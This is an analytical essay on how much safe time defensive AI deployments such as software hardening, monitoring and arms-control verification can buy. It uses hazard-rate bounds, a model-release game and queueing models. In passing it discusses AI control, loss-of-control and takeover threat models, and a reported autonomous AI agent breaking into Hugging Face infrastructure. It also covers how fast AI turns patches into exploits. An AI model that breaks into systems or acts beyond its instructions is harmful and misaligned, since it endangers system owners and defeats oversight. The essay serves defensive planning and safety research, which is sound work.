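# Estimating how much safe time defensive AI deployments actually buy

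## Why defensive uses of AI are expected to buy time

Defensive deployment means using AI to harden computer systems against attack, monitor for attacks, or verify that parties to an agreement are keeping it. Some researchers who fear a catastrophe from more advanced AI hope that doing this early would postpone the catastrophe and leave more time for research that might prevent it. Estimates of how much time it would add depend on factors that have little to do with the quality of the defensive tools, such as how fast rivals move and how people use the extra time.

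The research in question is about the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that do what people want even once they are more capable than the people overseeing them. Developers train a system rather than programming its aims directly, so they have to judge from its behaviour what it has learned, and a system can behave well during training for reasons that stop applying later. Misjudging a weak system does little harm, but misjudging a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends of their own and nobody can stop them. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith counts it as victory if humanity avoids loss of control and still gets the main benefits of superintelligent AI. If humanity avoids it by giving up some of those benefits, he calls the result "costly non-failure", which he would accept if he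 had to.

Early superhuman AI, which comes before superintelligence, means systems that beat expert humans at some important tasks but that people can still direct and check. In software security, AI is close to this stage or has reached it. When the AI developer Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

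OpenAI's former superalignment team planned, as Carlsmith recounts, to have AI work on alignment itself. The plan was roughly to build an automated alignment researcher of about human level, then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. But a proposal for aligning a superintelligence is hard to check, and it would come from a system whose own aims are in doubt. A fix for a software flaw is easier to check, because an engineer can reproduce the crash, read the proposed fix and run the test again. So a developer could give early systems bounded jobs of this sort well before it trusted them with the whole alignment problem. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, proposes roughly this approach. Developers would put "huge amounts of AI labor" into buying time before AIs are fit to take over from human researchers, and meanwhile rely on AI control (methods for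 getting useful work out of a system while allowing that it may be working against you).

### Hardening, monitoring and verification

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could exploit. NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls in its glossary entry *vulnerability*. An exploit is a tool, often code, that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability or makes it less serious. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about, so they have not written a patch for it.

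Hardening consists largely of finding vulnerabilities and patching them before anyone uses them. For example, through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview while withholding it from general release. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported it, and the maintainers patched it. An attacker who later gets an equally good model will not find that flaw on any machine that has the patch. Nobody knows whether an attacker would otherwise have found it, and its age shows that it was plainly hard to find, so the patch may not have prevented an attack.

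Monitoring shortens the time in which an intruder can work unnoticed, though it does not fix vulnerabilities. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and several of those signals together pointed to the break-in. The intruder had by then reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the monitoring gave the company the chance to respond. A developer could monitor its own AI agents in the same way, in case they begin to act outside their instructions.

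The best example for verification is still a proposal. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the training of advanced AI. Each would want evidence that the other was complying, and some of it might come from the chips, if their built-in software (firmware) could report or restrict how their owners used them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, doubts that such features would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. She finds them potentially promising for checking a US–China agreement, though much technical work remains. AI systems could help build and test these tools and analyze the data they report.

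Verification could buy time even when each side wants to win, because it could give each government confidence that the other is holding back. Carlsmith gives the example of a country that expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither of them rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has a strong case for racing too. But racing while the rival holds back adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that. The country therefore has reason to hold back as long as it can be confident that its rival is doing the same. Carlsmith concedes that verification would not sway a government that thinks the risk is imaginary, and he doubts how far AI labour can bring about a pause if political will is missing.

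### Where the idea comes from

*Ways to buy time*, an earlier plan posted on a forum by late 2022, recommends talking to AI researchers about the risks, demonstrating alignment failures, holding coordination events and promoting safety standards at AI companies, but does not list defensive uses of AI. The post assumes that the arrival date of advanced AI depends largely on the culture of the leading developers, so its recommendations are meant to persuade them to slow down. Defensive deployment can gain time even if nobody slows down, provided that the world's defences improve faster than AI becomes more dangerous.

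The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, earlier discussed using a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", one action that would drastically improve humanity's position. Carlsmith regards this as a generalized version of a strategy that aims first for safe access to useful AI labour. He dislikes the frame because it tends to assume that doom is the default and distracts from the many smaller improvements by many people that might add up to the same result. Patching software is an example of these smaller improvements.

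Carlsmith's own model is more general. Each developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far, and a *safety range*, which extends up to the most powerful system it could develop or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and he names three "security factors" that help:

- **Safety progress** extends the range.
- **Risk evaluation** locates the frontier and the limit of the range, and forecasts where the next step will land.
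- **Capability restraint** holds the frontier back when the next step would be unsafe.

Hardening falls under safety progress, because a better-defended world leaves a rogue AI fewer options. Verification falls under capability restraint. Monitoring fits two categories, because it limits what an AI agent can get away with and whatever it catches is evidence of how dangerous the agents are.

The model gives a crude first account of where the time comes from. Suppose hardening raises the limit of the safety range by a fixed amount while frontier capability rises at a steady rate. The time gained is that amount divided by that rate, so if the frontier rises twice as fast, the same hardening gains half as much time. Carlsmith warns that the model is highly simplified. Capability has many dimensions, safety comes in degrees, and there are several developers, so one can stay well inside its safety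 range while another leaves its own.

For a fuller treatment of automated alignment research, Carlsmith refers readers to Joshua Clymer's 2025 plan, which takes the perspective of a single developer near the frontier. This matters for the estimate because a lone developer cannot make its rivals wait. It can spend its lead, the months by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, on safety work instead of further progress. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", and it yields only as much time as the lead contained. Hardening depends less on which company is ahead, since a patch to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

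### Societal adaptation

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) came to defensive AI by asking what society should do once a dangerous capability can no longer be restricted to a few users. They describe a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Most proposals for governing advanced AI act on the first two steps, by changing which systems developers build and who gets them. *Adaptation* takes those two steps as given and acts on the other three.

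Three kinds of adaptation could reduce the harm from a terrorist group using AI to attack a power grid. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance through better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them. *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by using AI to find and patch vulnerabilities. *Remedy* limits the damage after a successful attack, for instance with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. Under this scheme, hardening and monitoring are both forms of adaptation, but verifying limits on AI training is not, because it affects which AI systems get built.

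They argue for adaptation because AI is hard to contain for long. Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, so more and more organisations will be able to do it. Some will release models without safeguards, and small teams can often remove safeguards cheaply where they exist. Two of the recommendations amount to a plan for using the time before these capabilities spread. Developers should release frontier systems in stages, to give society more time to adapt, and governments should encourage them to provide AI for defence, so that the best systems find and fix vulnerabilities faster than widely available ones can exploit them.

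The framework describes a reduction in harm at a *given level* of spread, and converting that reduction into months requires knowing how fast the capability is spreading. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why there is a delay between the first developers reaching a capability and others catching up. Better chips and algorithms lower the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders reach new levels of performance, so they tend to reach dangerous capabilities before everyone else. This gives defenders a period in which they have a capability that attackers lack. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She would use it for much besides AI, including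 training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a major attack.

### The argument, and the numbers it needs

Put together, the case for buying time with defensive AI has four premises, and each of them needs a number.

1. The deployment delays a catastrophe. (By how much does it lower the chance of a named catastrophe, and for how long?)
2. The delay is long enough to matter. (How many months is it, and how many does the research need?)
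3. Competitors do not consume it. (What share of the delay disappears because rivals keep advancing?)
4. The people who gain the time spend it on work that lowers the risk. (What share of the effort goes to alignment, and how productive is it?)

The argument depends on every premise, so one bad number can undermine it. Suppose hardening delays a catastrophe by twelve months, rivals' progress uses up eight of them, and half the effort in the remaining four goes to alignment. The result is the equivalent of two months of alignment work. Readers could not work this out from a report that defenders had patched many flaws.

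Whether defensive uses of AI can be expected to buy time depends on the type of catastrophe. Toner's argument concerns misuse, where people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, and she says she is much less hopeful about AI takeover. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, including biotechnology, may favour the attacker so heavily that even a better model does not help the defender much. Bernardi and colleagues consider a loss of control in which institutions gradually hand their decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, a process that software patches would not slow. Evidence from cybersecurity is therefore relevant to takeover only to the extent that an AI would have to break into computer systems.

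The stated expectations about timing are hard to reconcile. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years, and that frontier capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months. The commenter on *The Checklist* wants more than three years between the first AIs that can replace human researchers and the point when competition forces developers to build substantially superhuman ones. A head start of a few months in one field falls far short of that, unless defenders can renew it with each new model. Anthropic is attempting something like this. Since 6 October 2026, it has let vetted security professionals apply for three tiers of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks on cyber work.

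The time gained is harder to estimate because rivals can use it too. A company that pauses while others carry on loses its lead. One that makes the world's software more secure, then races ahead on the grounds that the world is now safer, uses up the time it gained. Even if every developer paused, it would still be unclear how the time would be used. Carlsmith thinks time still matters if AIs do most or all of the alignment research, because they need time to do it too. But the most extreme kind of pause, which halts nearly all AI development, can also halt the alignment research it was meant to allow time for.

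## What counts as safe time, and how to measure it

*Safe time* is the period during which the probability of a named catastrophe stays below a stated level. *Time bought* is the safe time with a defensive deployment minus the safe time without it. Suppose the chance that an AI-assisted attack blacks out a country for weeks would pass 10% in five months. If hardening the grid delays that to nine months, it has bought four months. Time bought can be negative, for instance if attackers steal the model the defenders were using.

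An estimate of safe time means little unless the estimator specifies which event counts as the catastrophe, what would have happened without the deployment, and how much risk is tolerable.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the apparent disagreement between forecasts of advanced AI to different definitions of the event being forecast. In one expert survey it discusses, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The paper distinguishes technical capability, deployment and societal change, and catastrophes can be divided in a similar way. An AI can find a way into a grid's control system long before anyone uses that access, and someone can use it without causing a month-long blackout. Spare transformers might delay such a blackout by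 years without changing the date of the first break-in.

The comparison case is a guess, because nobody can observe it. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* (Anzai, Kobayashi et al., 2020) had to make a similar guess to estimate how long China's travel restrictions had delayed a major COVID-19 epidemic in Japan. The study fitted an exponential curve to the cases found outside China before the Wuhan lockdown could have had any effect, then extended it by ten days. The curve gave 321 cases, but doctors had diagnosed only 95, so the restrictions had prevented about 226 (95% confidence interval 86 to 449). All of that uncertainty comes from the curve, since the 95 cases were counted. An estimate for AI needs the same kind of projection but has no case counts to start from.

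Anzai and colleagues compared the dates by which an epidemic became more likely than not, which amounts to tolerating a 50% risk. Few people would call a 50% chance of losing control of AI safe. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes capping the risk each frontier company may run per month, for example at 1%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around such a cap. A company could stay within its monthly cap all year and still break a 10% limit on total risk, because twelve months at 1% each compound to about 11%. The limit on total risk also needs a fixed start date, because safe time would never run out if the 10% allowance reset every January.

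### Three clocks

People who want more time for alignment research face three different deadlines, and a defence can move one without moving the others.

The *attack clock* runs until the risk from human misuse of AI, or from attacks by AI systems weaker than the frontier, passes the tolerated level. It depends on when attackers gain a fixed level of ability. Toner distinguishes such fixed-capability targets from frontier targets, which concern only the most advanced systems. She notes that, as costs fall, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

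The *oversight clock* runs until someone builds AI too capable for people to direct and check. This is a frontier target, so Toner's case for adaptation does not apply to it. Gan's model covers this period, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

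Delay alone may not make the stretch safer. Gan separates *state hazard*, which builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in the world, from *step hazard*, which comes with each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. A delay lowers the risk only if people use it to learn something that makes later models safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a pause. It adds the exposure during the pause to the later hazard, which extra safety knowledge has reduced. The scenario also puts three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the second half of the rise in capability. On that assumption, a month spent halfway up is more dangerous than a month spent at the bottom, a difference that calendar time doesn't measure.

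The *rival clock* runs until a rival overtakes the leading developer. It can run for longer than the lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months but thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Being overtaken matters because the former leader can no longer set the pace and the new leader may be less careful, though it is not a catastrophe in itself. A rival can also be dangerous without ever taking the lead. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 10.3% chance of global catastrophe remains even though both sides comply with a 36-month pause. The follower, whose safety research is slower, accounts for 8.9 of those percentage points.

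Hardening mainly extends the attack clock. Suppose the attack clock has 6 months left, the oversight clock 10, and the rival clock 12. A big hardening effort delays attacks by a year, while frontier training continues as before. How much safe time does the hardening add?

- If the named event is a mass cyberattack, it has bought 12 months.
- If the event is any AI catastrophe, it has bought about 4 months, because safe time now ends when the oversight clock runs out in month 10.
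- If the event is loss of control to a frontier system, it has bought nothing. The dangerous model arrives on the same day as it would have without the hardening.

The headline "a year of safety" would be accurate for the cyberattack but would badly mislead an alignment researcher who had to finish their work before the dangerous model arrived.

The separation is not perfect. An AI that has to break into computers to escape control would find hardened ones more difficult, so hardening might make that model less dangerous without delaying its arrival. Hardening can also slow a rival. Pilz and colleagues list industrial espionage among the ways capabilities spread, and a developer with secure systems is less likely to have its model stolen. But that benefit comes from securing a handful of AI companies, not from patching the world's firewalls, which does not slow a training run.

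### From hazard to months

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability that the catastrophe has happened by then is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 10% limit on that probability is therefore a limit of ln(1/0.9), about 0.105, on the cumulative hazard. Safe time ends when the cumulative hazard reaches this limit.

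If the hazard is a constant 2% a month, safe time is ln(1/0.9)/0.02, or about 5.3 months. Halving the hazard doubles the safe time to 10.5 months, and cutting it to a tenth multiplies the safe time by ten. These figures are illustrations, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened and so there is no record to measure its hazard rate from.

A constant hazard is a poor assumption if attackers get a better model every few months. Suppose instead that the hazard starts at 2% a month and doubles every four months. For a starting hazard *h* and a doubling time *d*, the cumulative hazard after *t* months is

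*H*(*t*) = *h* × (*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1).

Setting this equal to the budget *L* and solving for *t* gives the safe time:

*T* = *d* × log₂(1 + *L* × ln 2 / (*h* × *d*)).

With these numbers, safe time is about 3.7 months. Halving the hazard adds about 2.3 months, raising it to 6.0, but this is less than half the gain from halving a constant hazard. Larger reductions widen the difference.

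| Cut in hazard (illustrative) | Time bought, constant hazard | Time bought, hazard doubling every 4 months | Most it could buy with that doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 5.3 months | 2.3 months | 4.0 months |
| To a tenth | 47 months | 9.6 months | 13.3 months |
| To a hundredth | 522 months | 22.4 months | 26.6 months |

The amount of safe time also depends on how much risk is tolerated. Halving the growing hazard adds about 0.4 months if the limit is 1%, and about 3.6 months if it is 50%. Two analysts who agree on every fact about attackers and defenders could therefore report very different amounts of time if they set different limits.

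### The most that a cut can buy

If a hazard doubles every *d*, cutting it by a factor of *k* adds at most *d* × log₂(*k*) of safe time. The last column of the table follows from this general bound.

To see why, call that length of time *D*. A cut by a factor *k* is worth log₂(*k*) halvings, and growth undoes one halving in every doubling time, so after *D* months the hazard is back to its starting level. From then on, the hardened world faces the same hazard the unhardened world would have faced *D* months earlier. Its budget would last exactly *D* months longer if it had run no risk in those first *D* months, but it has run some, so the budget lasts less than *D* months longer. The argument still works if the hazard grows faster than *d* implies, because growth then undoes the cut earlier.

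If safe time is defined by a cap on the monthly hazard instead of a limit on the total, the time bought is exactly *D*, provided the hazard starts below the cap. This is because only the current hazard level matters, and the hardened world reaches every level *D* months later.

Each halving of the hazard therefore adds at most one doubling time, whether it is the first halving or the tenth. In the illustration, removing 90% of the hazard adds at most 13.3 months. Removing 90% of what remains adds at most another 13.3, although the remaining risks are probably the hardest to find. Defenders can also gain from slower growth. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, the maximum gain from any given cut would double.

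Gan also measures safety research in halvings of the hazard. In that model's scenario, the most capable system would have about 57 times the permitted monthly hazard if nobody had done any safety research, so the developer needs about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Under the rival clock, the developer has at most 30 months in total (18 for development at full speed and 12 of delay). If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no schedule could both keep the promised level of safety and meet that deadline.

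Research on epidemics offers a partial check on the bound, since infections also grow exponentially. *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza* models the delay before influenza spreads to another country. For a strain in which each case infects 1.5 others, cutting the number of travellers from 400 a day to 100 raises the median delay from 57 days to 66, and a further cut to 10 a day raises it to 83. Each halving adds about 4.5 days in the first cut and 5.1 in the second, close to the fixed return that the formula predicts. Faster growth has a much larger effect on the delay. With 400 travellers a day and each case infecting 3.5 others, the median is only 17 days. *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* reports a similar result from its model of the 2009 flu pandemic, in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the travel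 restrictions and stays below 20 days for every country.

A defence may gain much less time than the bound allows. Anzai and colleagues estimated that the restrictions of 2020 had cut exported cases by 70%, while the number of cases doubled about every five days. If the risk of an epidemic had also fallen by 70%, the bound would have allowed a delay of almost nine days. The study found a delay of two days at most, and less than one in some scenarios. A few undetected travellers are enough to start an epidemic, so removing 70% of the cases removed much less than 70% of the risk. Software has the same problem whenever an intruder needs only one way in. Patching 70% of the flaws does not necessarily cut the hazard by 70%, so *k* has to measure the hazard, not the share of flaws patched.

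### When the bound fails or misleads

The bound assumes that the hazard keeps growing and that growth can undo any cut. Growth cannot undo the cut from some barriers. If only a hand-operated wheel can open a dam's gates, no attacker can open them remotely, however skilled at hacking. For that route *k* is infinite, and the bound sets no limit on the safe time gained.

Attackers who can't exploit software can still use other means, such as engineered pathogens. Suppose software accounts for half the total hazard, other means account for the rest, and both halves double every four months. Perfect software security would halve the total, so it would buy at most four months. For AI takeover, nobody knows how much of the hazard comes through software.

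The bound also fails if the hazard levels off. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. For instance, programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and further progress matters little. If attacking ability reached such a ceiling, hardening would start to work as it does against a constant hazard. Suppose the hazard doubles once, from 2% a month to 4%, and then stops growing. In that case, cutting it to a tenth adds about 24 months of safe time, well above the 13.3 that the bound would allow if growth continued. But once the leaders stop improving, weaker actors can catch up with them, and defenders lose the advantage of having the better model.

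Sudden jumps in capability, by contrast, can reduce the safe time a defense buys. Measured performance tends to rise smoothly, but Pilz and colleagues point out that new capabilities can emerge abruptly. Toner raises the possibility that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the earlier example of a growing hazard, cutting the hazard to an eighth buys about 8.5 months if there is no jump. If the hazard jumps eightfold at the end of month three, both with and without the defense, the same cut buys about 2.2 months. The 12-month upper bound still holds, but it is useless for planning, and no one could have predicted the jump from the earlier doubling time.

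Measuring how fast cyber capability doubles would not be enough to determine how fast hazard grows, because hazard also depends on who wants to attack and what they can reach. If a new model can complete attacks twice as long as its predecessor could, the hazard might double, or it might barely change if the people using the model have no reason to attack.

### Withholding a capability and hardening against it

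A developer delays attacks in two ways when it gives a model to defenders first. Some attackers have to wait while the developer withholds the model from everyone else, which is a *withholding delay*. Defenders can also fix weaknesses in their systems during that time, making attacks less likely to succeed once attackers have a comparable model. This effect is a *hardening delay*. The withholding delay ends when attackers get the capability, but the hardening delay can last longer.

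Withholding a new AI system can postpone attacks, but it does not by itself strengthen defenses, so the world may be just as vulnerable when the embargo ends. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of an AI system as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. A public release gives both sides the new system and an embargo leaves both with the previous generation, so neither choice gives the defender an advantage. Only early access for the defender puts it ahead, and in this game the defender's welfare depends more on the gap between the two sides' capabilities than on how capable they are overall.

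How long withholding a model delays attacks depends on who the attackers are. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that it delays only those with no other route to a comparable model. A state might steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average, while ordinary defenders need 1.43 years, so withholding delays defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to stop. Withholding does not delay a hostile state that already has a substitute, though it may still stop amateurs.

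Commey also tests whether a head start is real. The selected defenders have to put their protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the model's public release. If defenders finish at an average rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and public release comes after a time τ, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year head start then succeeds only about 11% of the time, and even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine. At the baseline rates, the selected defenders need about five months and attackers 1.05 years, and the same one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. This test is strict, because a patch that arrives after attackers have caught up counts as a failure even though it still lowers the hazard from then on.

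Toner's "adaptation buffer" mixes the two delays in another way. She suggests lengthening the buffer either by slowing the spread of a capability, which delays attackers, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, which gives defenders longer to prepare but does not delay attackers. An earlier forecast lengthens the buffer even if nobody acts on it, but in that case it adds no safe time.

It is easy to credit defenders' work with a delay that came from withholding the model. Suppose a developer gives defenders a model six months before public release, and they use that time to cut the later hazard to a quarter of what it would have been. Assume that withholding shifts the attackers' whole hazard curve by six months, and that the hazard doubles every four months. The hardening then adds at most eight months, the time the hazard takes to quadruple, so the whole policy adds at most 14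 months compared with immediate public release. But if the developer would otherwise have withheld the model from everyone for those six months, attackers would have waited anyway, and giving defenders the model adds at most eight months.

Adding the six months that defenders spent working is a cruder mistake, because the value of that work is already counted in the eight months gained from the hardening.

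A less obvious error is to estimate *k* from the number of attacks. There may be few attacks during the head start because attackers do not have the model yet. If the analyst credits the quiet months to hardening, *k* already includes the effect of withholding, and adding another six months counts it again. A better method is to run the same attacking model against patched and unpatched copies of a system and compare how often it gets in. This holds the attacker's capability fixed, much as Bernardi and colleagues do when they define adaptation. The result would still cover only the systems and attack methods tested, so the analyst would need a separate estimate of how much of the total hazard they represent.

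## The race between finding, fixing and exploiting a flaw

Hardening protects a machine only if the fix is installed before the attacker reaches it, so how much hardening reduces the hazard depends partly on speed. For each flaw, defenders and attackers go through a series of steps, and the result depends on how long each step takes and which steps AI can shorten.

### Two pipelines

A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for people to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit. Landolt and colleagues, whose game of model release was discussed in the previous section, treat these extra steps as the defender's basic handicap. The defender can't skip testing, because a patch that breaks a hospital's software may do as much harm as an attack. The defender also can't make other people install the patch.

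Attackers get a second route to an exploit when the patch ships. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, a technique called patch diffing. The changes often reveal the flaw, so attackers don't have to search for it themselves. The resulting exploit works on any machine whose owner hasn't yet installed the patch, so releasing a patch increases the risk to people who are slow to install it.

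This race is usually managed through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells only the developer, who has a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to ship a patch before the finder goes public. Landolt and colleagues say this works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the developer patches it before someone else finds it, and turning the patch into an exploit takes longer than installing it. They argue that AI weakens all three conditions, so they look to the release of the model, rather than the disclosure of flaws, to give defenders a head start.

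### The release game

The laboratory moves first by committing to a window, the number of weekly rounds in which the defender has the new model and the attacker still has the previous one. A public release is a window of zero rounds, and an embargo is a window of all 48.

In each round, the defender and the attacker each attempt one step on one flaw. The chance of success depends on the player's model, and a failed attempt uses up the round. Shipping a patch always succeeds. Another 11% of all machines then install it each week, so all of them have it in about nine weeks, in line with an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. An attacker with a finished exploit can use it in every remaining round, and each use does damage proportional to the share of machines still unpatched. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's result minus a penalty for each week of withholding.

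Nobody has measured the probabilities, so Landolt and colleagues had a panel of language models estimate them from benchmark results. A step that succeeds with probability *p* in each round takes 1/*p* rounds on average. With Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 0.31 chance per round of detecting a given flaw and a 0.26 chance of building the exploit, so the attack takes an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 rounds. The defender has the same chance of detecting the flaw, then a 0.31 chance per round of writing the patch and a 0.37 chance of testing it. Shipping the patch takes one more round, which brings the defender's average to about 10.2. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, its chances drop to 0.22 for detection and 0.14 for building the exploit, and it needs about 11.7 rounds.

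The same sum for all five models in the study gives these averages:

| Model that both sides have | Attacker's rounds to a working exploit | Defender's rounds to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Landolt and colleagues write that the attacker finishes first when both sides have the same model. On these averages, that is true only from Opus 4.5 onwards. With the two oldest models, the defender finishes first despite having more steps. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on the estimated rates as well as the number of steps. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the rate for building exploits rises more than sixfold, while the rates for writing and testing patches roughly triple.

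The averages also don't show how much the outcome depends on luck. If both sides have Mythos Preview, these rates give the defender about a 25% chance of shipping a patch before the attacker has an exploit. If the attacker is one model behind, the chance nearly doubles, to about 49%. Even a patch that ships first protects few people initially. If both sides took exactly their average times, the patch would have been out for a week and a half when the exploit was ready, and only about 17% of machines would have it.

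The full game also includes patch diffing and the choice of which flaw to work on. When both sides have the same model, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's total loss barely changes, from 13.79 to 13.22, where one unit is the damage from one attack when no machine has the patch. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides improve but the defender ends up hardly better off. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attack frequency falls to 0.26 and the loss to 9.47.

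The laboratory's best window is 12 rounds if there is one flaw and 24 rounds, or 168 days, if there are two. The 24-round window achieves most of what a lasting gap would, with an attack frequency of 0.27 and a loss 3.48 units lower than under public release. The laboratory stops withholding when another week would prevent less damage than the week costs. Landolt and colleagues chose that cost, 0.05 units a week, because no public data could supply it. A higher cost would shorten the window, so the 168 days should not be read as the safe time gained or as a forecast of how long a head start lasts.

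The fall in attack frequency is more useful for estimating the time gained. If the hazard is proportional to attack frequency and doubles every four months, as in the earlier illustration, cutting the frequency from 0.34 to 0.26 gains at most about a month and a half. Some of that is withholding delay, because the attacker has a weaker model.

### How far to trust the game

GPT-5.1 estimated the rates by playing all five members of a panel, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Landolt and colleagues redrew the rates 150 times for each new model, within the range of the panel's disagreement, and early access for defenders came out best in 80% to 95% of the draws. This shows that the conclusion holds despite the disagreement among the five roles, but it could still be wrong if all five share an error.

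At least one rate looks far too low. The panel gives an attacker with Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of turning a patch into an exploit, or an average wait of about three and a half weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, did it in 30 minutes with the help of a language model, using patches for React, a widely used framework for building websites. That is one experienced person with one set of patches, but the difference is about a thousandfold. Landolt and colleagues do find that this rate affects their results less than any other. They explain that diffing a patch and building an exploit from scratch are about equally fast, so an attacker who loses one route can take the other. This explanation would no longer hold if diffing took minutes.

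The rates of testing and writing patches have the most influence. An AI developer that wants to help defenders might therefore do better to speed up testing than to find more flaws.

The game also leaves out things that would shorten the head start. It has only one attacker, although several working independently would usually produce the first exploit sooner. It also has only one laboratory, so no rival can release a comparable model in week 10 and end a window that should have lasted until week 24. A later section covers how long the real head start lasted. But the game exaggerates the damage, because its attacker ignores costs.

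The game allows at most three flaws, to keep the computation simple. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reportedly fixed 271 flaws that it found with Mythos Preview before the model's public release. The best window doubled when the number of flaws went from one to two, but largely because each side can take only one action per round, so extrapolating from that result to 271 flaws would be unwise.

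### When repairs cannot keep up

Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if nobody has time to fix them. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote on a security mailing list in April 2026 that the projects' processes were "bursting at the seams" because of the volume of reports (Stanley, 2026, *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*).

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can describe when a flood of discoveries becomes a lasting backlog. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) models flaws as work arriving at a repair team with limited capacity. The backlog grows whenever valid discoveries arrive faster than the team can fix them. How it develops after that depends on whether programmers keep adding new flaws.

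Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, a new model finds 4% of the remaining ones each week, and the team can fix 20 a week. At first the model finds 40 a week, so the backlog of known but unfixed flaws grows. It peaks at about 150 in week 17, when the model has found half the flaws and is finding only 20 a week. The team clears the backlog around week 40. But if programmers add 30 new flaws a week, discoveries never drop below 30 a week, and the backlog grows until the team can fix flaws faster. A head start of several months might be enough in the first case but not in the second, however good the model is at finding flaws.

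Faghani also simulates how break-ins spread through 260 connected systems when AI makes discovery eight times faster. According to the abstract, dividing up a network with central hubs can limit the spread better than faster repair alone, but the results for such a network suggest the opposite. The measure of compromised systems, weighted by importance, is 0.66 when repair capacity is doubled, 0.83 when connections are weakened by 60%, and 0.62 when both are done.

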